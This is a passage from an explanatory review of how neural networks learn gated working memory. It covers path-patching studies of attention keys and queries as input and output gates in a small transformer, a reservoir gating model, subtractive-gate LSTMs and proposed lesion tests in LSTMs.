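The right answer to item 4 is "different", even though register 0 held D earlier and register 1 holds it now. The best shortcut Traylor and colleagues tried was to answer "same" whenever an earlier "store" item had the same register and symbol. This gets item 4 wrong, so the item can reveal a network that uses the shortcut. Overall, the shortcut was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for always answering "different".

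Their transformer had two layers with two attention heads each, and no other processing between them. It trained on 100,000 sequences of ten judgements, going through them 60 times. For every token, an attention head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the current token's query determines how much the head reads from each position $i$:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}, \qquad r = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

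A Neural Turing Machine's search by content has nearly the same form, but here every token automatically gets its own key and value, and the network never erases them.

Traylor and colleagues chose a model that answered every test item correctly. Its first layer gathered each item's instruction, register and symbol at the symbol's position. The second layer then directed 70.2 percent of its attention to the item last stored in the relevant register.

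### Tracing an answer with path patching

Traylor and colleagues used path patching to test whether the model's answers depended on this attention. Path patching is an interchange intervention limited to one route between two parts of a network.

To test whether the word "store" in item 2 affects the answer to item 5 through item 2's key, an experimenter can run the original sequence and a corrupted copy in which item 2 says "ignore", and record the activity in both. The experimenter then runs the original again, but computes item 2's key in the second layer from the first layer's output in the corrupted run. All other keys, queries and values stay as they were. The second layer recalculates its attention and its answer. If the answer to item 5 changes from "same" to "different", the instruction affects it through that key.

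For the sequence above, a network that gates through keys and queries should respond to such edits as follows:

| Edit | Item the network reads | Answer to item 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, which contains C | same |
| Key of item 2, from "store" to "ignore" | 1, which contains D | different |
| Key of item 2, from register 0 to register 1 | 1, which contains D | different |
| Query of item 5, from register 0 to register 1 | 3, which contains D | different |
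| Query of item 5, from "ignore" to "store" | 2, which contains C | same |

In Traylor and colleagues' model, changing the instruction or register in a stored item's key moved attention away from that item and changed the answer as predicted in every test case. Across the test set, keys of "store" items received 86.8 percent of the second layer's attention, and keys of "ignore" items received 0.4 percent. Keys with the right register received 92.5 percent, and keys with the wrong register received 3.3 percent.

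Changing the register in the query moved attention to the item stored in the other register. Changing the instruction or symbol in the query had no effect, and no edit to the query made the model read an "ignore" item. Traylor and colleagues concluded that keys act as input gates, because they determine which items later tokens can attend to, and that queries act as output gates, because they select one of those items.

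### Twenty more models

Traylor and colleagues then trained 20 more models that differed only in their random starting weights. Five answered every test item correctly, and the other 15 scored between 94 and 99.99 percent. The researchers looked for the same kind of gating in each model by patching only the key of the relevant stored item, or only the query of the current item, and counting how often the answer changed as predicted.

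Three of the five perfect models reached 100 percent on both tests less than halfway through training. Many of the imperfect models failed the tests, with scores as low as 49 percent. In several models, the training error fell sharply at about the time both scores rose. Traylor and colleagues interpret this as the models suddenly learning a gating mechanism.

A model that fails these tests may still control its memory in another way. The model analysed in detail also kept a second copy of each item at the position of the answer, and a model that relied on this copy could fail both tests. The input also includes the correct answers to earlier items, so an ignored item marked "same" reveals what its register contains. The tests therefore measure how common one mechanism is, and may underestimate how many models learned to gate.

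### When the task makes gating necessary

Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) extended this work in a longer paper with the same title. They asked whether attention always produces such gates or only when the task requires them. In the original task, any symbol can appear in either register. In one simpler version, each register has its own symbols. In a second version, ignored items also have their own symbols, so the network can learn which symbols to ignore.

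Soni and colleagues also tested whether networks could handle register-symbol pairs that never occurred in training. For the original task, they kept 5 or 60 percent of the symbols out of one register or the other during training.

| Training task | Input gating | Output gating | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 5% of symbols held out | yes | yes | 99.8% | 99.7% |
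| Original, 60% of symbols held out | yes | yes | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Separate symbols for each register | yes | no | 94.6% | 77.2% |
| Separate symbols for each register and for ignored items | no | no | 80.8% | 88.6% |

The second and third columns give the path patching results. They show that the same architecture learns both kinds of gating, only one, or neither, depending on what the training task requires. This is the best evidence in either paper that training produced the gates.

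The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the networks in the last two rows had never seen any symbol in both registers, while the others had seen many in both. Greater variety in the training data could therefore explain some of the difference. The 60 percent result only partly rules out this explanation, because those networks still trained on 35 symbols per register, compared with 25 in the third row.

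Adding a third register lowered accuracy on the original task to 95.4 percent, and doubling the training time made little difference. Networks that had first learned the two-register task passed 95 percent within a few rounds of training on three registers. Earlier training on separate symbols helped much less. Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, likewise found that a transformer had more trouble learning when it had to track more symbols, even though it could see the entire past.

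Both results support a prediction from the brain models that the difficulty of learning to manage a memory can limit its capacity even when it has ample storage. In the model from *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, the prefrontal cortex can merge several items into one slot. Soni and colleagues recount that networks that could do this and had few slots did better than networks with one slot per item, because each additional slot makes it harder to learn where to write and read.

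### Hidden items remain in memory

A closed gate in PBWM keeps an item out of a stripe. In the transformer, "ignore" only gives the item a key that later queries don't match, and the item's value stays stored. Giving item 4 the key of a "store" item should therefore make the network read item 4's D, despite the instruction to ignore it. Soni and colleagues' measure of input gating also allowed for edits from "ignore" to "store".

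Replaced items also remain in memory. When an experimenter hides item 2 from item 5, the transformer instead reads the D in item 1, which item 2 should have replaced. In an LSTM, closing the input gate after C has replaced D can't bring D back. The transformer learns which items count as stored and which one to read, but it holds them by design. These experiments therefore don't show how a network learns to protect a memory from decay or overwriting.

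Another objection is that keys and queries always work together, so the network can't use one for input gating and the other for output gating. Soni and colleagues reply that brains also can't read out an item they never let in, and that patching a key has a different effect from patching a query. This answers the objection, but the architecture still supplies part of the division between input and output gating, because an item's own instruction is readily available when the network computes that item's key, and the current register is readily available when it computes the query. Training determines whether the network uses this information, as the versions with separate symbols show.

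### A gate in a random network

A recurrent network can also learn to gate without any gates in its equations. *A Robust Model of Gated Working Memory* (Strock, Hinaut and Rougier, 2019) uses a task in which a network receives a new random number $V$ between −1 and 1 at every step. When a trigger $T$ changes from 0 to 1, the network must store the current number and keep outputting it until the next trigger.

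They first solved the task by hand with three tanh units and an output $M$ that feeds back into the network:

$$X_1 = \tanh(bV), \quad X_2 = \tanh(bV + aT), \quad X_3 = \tanh(bM + aT),$$
$$M_{\text{new}} = (X_1 - X_2 + X_3)/b.$$

Let $a$ be 10 and $b$ 0.001, and suppose the memory holds 0.2 when the input is 0.7. Without a trigger, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 0.0007 and cancel out. $X_3$ is 0.0002, so the memory stays at 0.2. With a trigger, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are both almost exactly 1 and cancel out, and $X_1$ sets the memory to 0.7. Strock and colleagues showed that for small $b$ the model amounts to a GRU without a reset gate, with an update gate of $\tanh^2(aT)$. With the values used here and no triggers, a stored value of 1 would take about 4.5 million steps to fall to 0.5.

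None of the three units is purely a store or purely a gate. Setting each to zero in turn gives these values for the memory at the next step:

| Unit removed | Without a trigger (should be 0.2) | With a trigger (should be 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | −0.5 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 0.9 | about 1,000 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | about −1,000 |

$X_3$ holds the stored number between triggers, but removing it also disrupts writing, which requires $X_3$ to cancel $X_2$. Removing $X_1$ or $X_2$ lets the current input leak into the memory and prevents correct writing. Ablation would show that all three units matter in both phases, so an experimenter might conclude that the network has no division of labour. Recording the units in each phase would show how their roles alternate.

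Strock and colleagues then used a reservoir, a network whose internal connections are random and fixed. They trained only the weights from its 1,000 units to the output, which again fed back into the network. It stored numbers with a typical error of about 0.003, and the error was about the same when it was trained on only four different values. When it had to control three memories separately, the typical error rose to about 0.02.

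Strock and colleagues sorted the units by their input connections and found three groups whose combined contributions to the output matched those of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, with correlations above 0.999. These groups existed before training, because the input connections were random and fixed. Training only found output weights that made the groups' contributions cancel at the right times.

Lesions gave weaker support for the match. When Strock and colleagues silenced corresponding parts of the two networks, the correlations between their outputs were 0.30 for the first part, 0.14 for the second and 0.75 for the third. The small network's extreme outputs made the comparison difficult. Setting $b$ to 1 instead of 0.001 raised the correlations to between 0.86 and 0.98, but the small network could then no longer hold a memory, even without lesions.

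The reservoir also shows that a search for single units with steady activity can miss a working store. Input still enters the reservoir when its gate is closed, and many units follow the current input throughout the delay. In a version that stored digits from images, even the units that correlated most with the memory showed no sustained activity. In the basic task, about 100 units were enough to decode the stored number, and randomly chosen units seemed to work better than the units that tracked the number most closely.

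*A Simple Reservoir Model of Working Memory with Real Values* (2018), a forerunner of this model, suggested connecting many small gated reservoirs, as an LSTM connects its cells. *Transfer between long-term and short-term memory using Conceptors* (Strock, Rougier and Hinaut, 2020) instead added a long-term store to a gated reservoir, and information could pass between the two in either direction. Kruijne, Bohte and colleagues (2021) stayed closer to PBWM. They designed the gated memory themselves, and their model, WorkMATe, learned the internal actions that control it.

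### Inhibitory neurons as gates

The gates of an LSTM multiply, but to a first approximation inhibitory neurons subtract from the input of the cells they contact. Costa, Shillingford and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical microcircuits as gated-recurrent neural networks*, therefore designed an LSTM with subtractive gates, the subLSTM:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + z_t - i_t, \qquad h_t = \sigma(c_t) - o_t.$$

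Here $z_t$ is the candidate, which lies between 0 and 1. Costa and colleagues proposed that interconnected excitatory neurons in layer 5 of the cortex act as the memory cell, and that inhibitory neurons, mostly in other layers, act as the input and output gates. The forget gate still multiplies, but in one version they replaced it with a decay rate for each unit, fixed after training.

A subtractive gate blocks a candidate completely only if it equals the candidate. It must be 0.3 to block a candidate of 0.3 and 0.8 to block a candidate of 0.8, while a multiplicative gate would be 0 in both cases. A probe could therefore decode the blocked content from a closed subtractive gate. Copying a closed gate from one run to another usually changes nothing in an LSTM, but with subtractive gating, copying a gate of 0.8 into a run with a candidate of 0.3 would write −0.5 to the cell. The rule that a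 gating signal should depend on timing and not on content applies to multiplicative gates, and a researcher who applied it to inhibitory neurons could overlook real gates.

Costa and colleagues report that the subLSTM performed similarly to the LSTM. This holds for classifying handwritten digits, but in larger networks the LSTM was better at predicting words. With 650 units per layer, perplexity on the Penn Treebank was 64.3 for the LSTM, 76.2 for the subLSTM and 70.6 for the subLSTM with fixed decay. The fixed-decay version did better than the ordinary subLSTM, which suggests that a learned forget gate is not always essential if old content can fade. Greff and colleagues fixed the gate at 1, which prevents this fading. The experiments by Costa and colleagues show that subtractive gates can work in a trained network, but they don't test whether cortical neurons play the proposed roles.

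### What makes units specialise

The transformer learned to gate when the task required it, but a task that needs two separate memories may not produce two separate groups of units. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained simple recurrent networks to hold two bits, each with its own "on" and "off" signals. They divided the units into two equal groups in advance. In half of the networks, they added a training penalty on mutual information, which measures how much one group's activity reveals about the other's.

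All 40 networks, 20 with the penalty and 20 without, learned the task. With the penalty, each group mostly followed one bit, and an index of their separation averaged 0.62, compared with 0.07 without the penalty. The index depends on the groups chosen in advance, so it would also be low if specialised units were scattered across both groups. However, plots of individual units showed that most followed both bits when there was no penalty. The two bits might still be separable along directions that combine many units, as Saha and colleagues found for tasks.

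Tomoda and colleagues also found that the groups' activity specialised before their connections did, so a researcher who examined only the weights early in training could miss a division that recordings of activity would show. They contrast their method with earlier work by Yang and colleagues (2019), in which clusters of specialised units formed without such a penalty when a network learned many cognitive tasks. In Tomoda and colleagues' networks, the units specialised by item. Each group had to write, protect and hold its own bit, so the result does not show that training separates storage from gate control.

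### Predictions to test in an LSTM

Tasks that require selective updating are the brain models' most useful contribution to this research, because they specify what a network has to store, ignore and read at each step. O'Reilly and Frank compared an LSTM with PBWM on 1-2-AX, one of these tasks. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), LSTM agents did best on tasks that required rewriting memory. GRU agents were worse at generalising to new lengths, and agents with a simple recurrent network did far worse than both. This comparison shows that gates help with rewriting, but not which units control the gates.

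The distinction between input and output gating has also been only partly tested. Researchers have retrained LSTMs with each kind of gate removed in turn and recorded the activity of both kinds, but these experiments didn't test whether output gates can select one of several stored items, as PBWM's do. An LSTM trained on the reference-back task with two registers would have to make that selection, and path patching or interchange interventions could show whether its output gates do so.

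Predictions about lesions have the least support in LSTMs. If Baier and colleagues' results in stroke patients carry over, damage to gating should let distractors in, while damage to storage should reduce how much the network can hold. Ablation has located storage in LSTMs, but it has not yet shown that removing a gate-controlling unit lets distractors in. The reference-back task could distinguish these kinds of damage by the errors they cause. Suppose register 0 contains C, register 1 contains D, and the network then reads an E for register 0 that it should ignore. The experimenter tests register 0 with each of the three symbols in separate runs:

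| Damage | Symbol that the network should call "same" |
|---|---|
| None | C |
| The input gate stays open for the ignored item | E |
| The output gate selects register 1 | D |
| Register 0 loses its content | none reliably |

The test assumes that the network stores the registers separately. An LSTM might instead store "C in 0, D in 1" as a single pattern, as it could with 1-2-AX. Damage to almost any part of the network could then disturb both registers, and the errors would not match the table.
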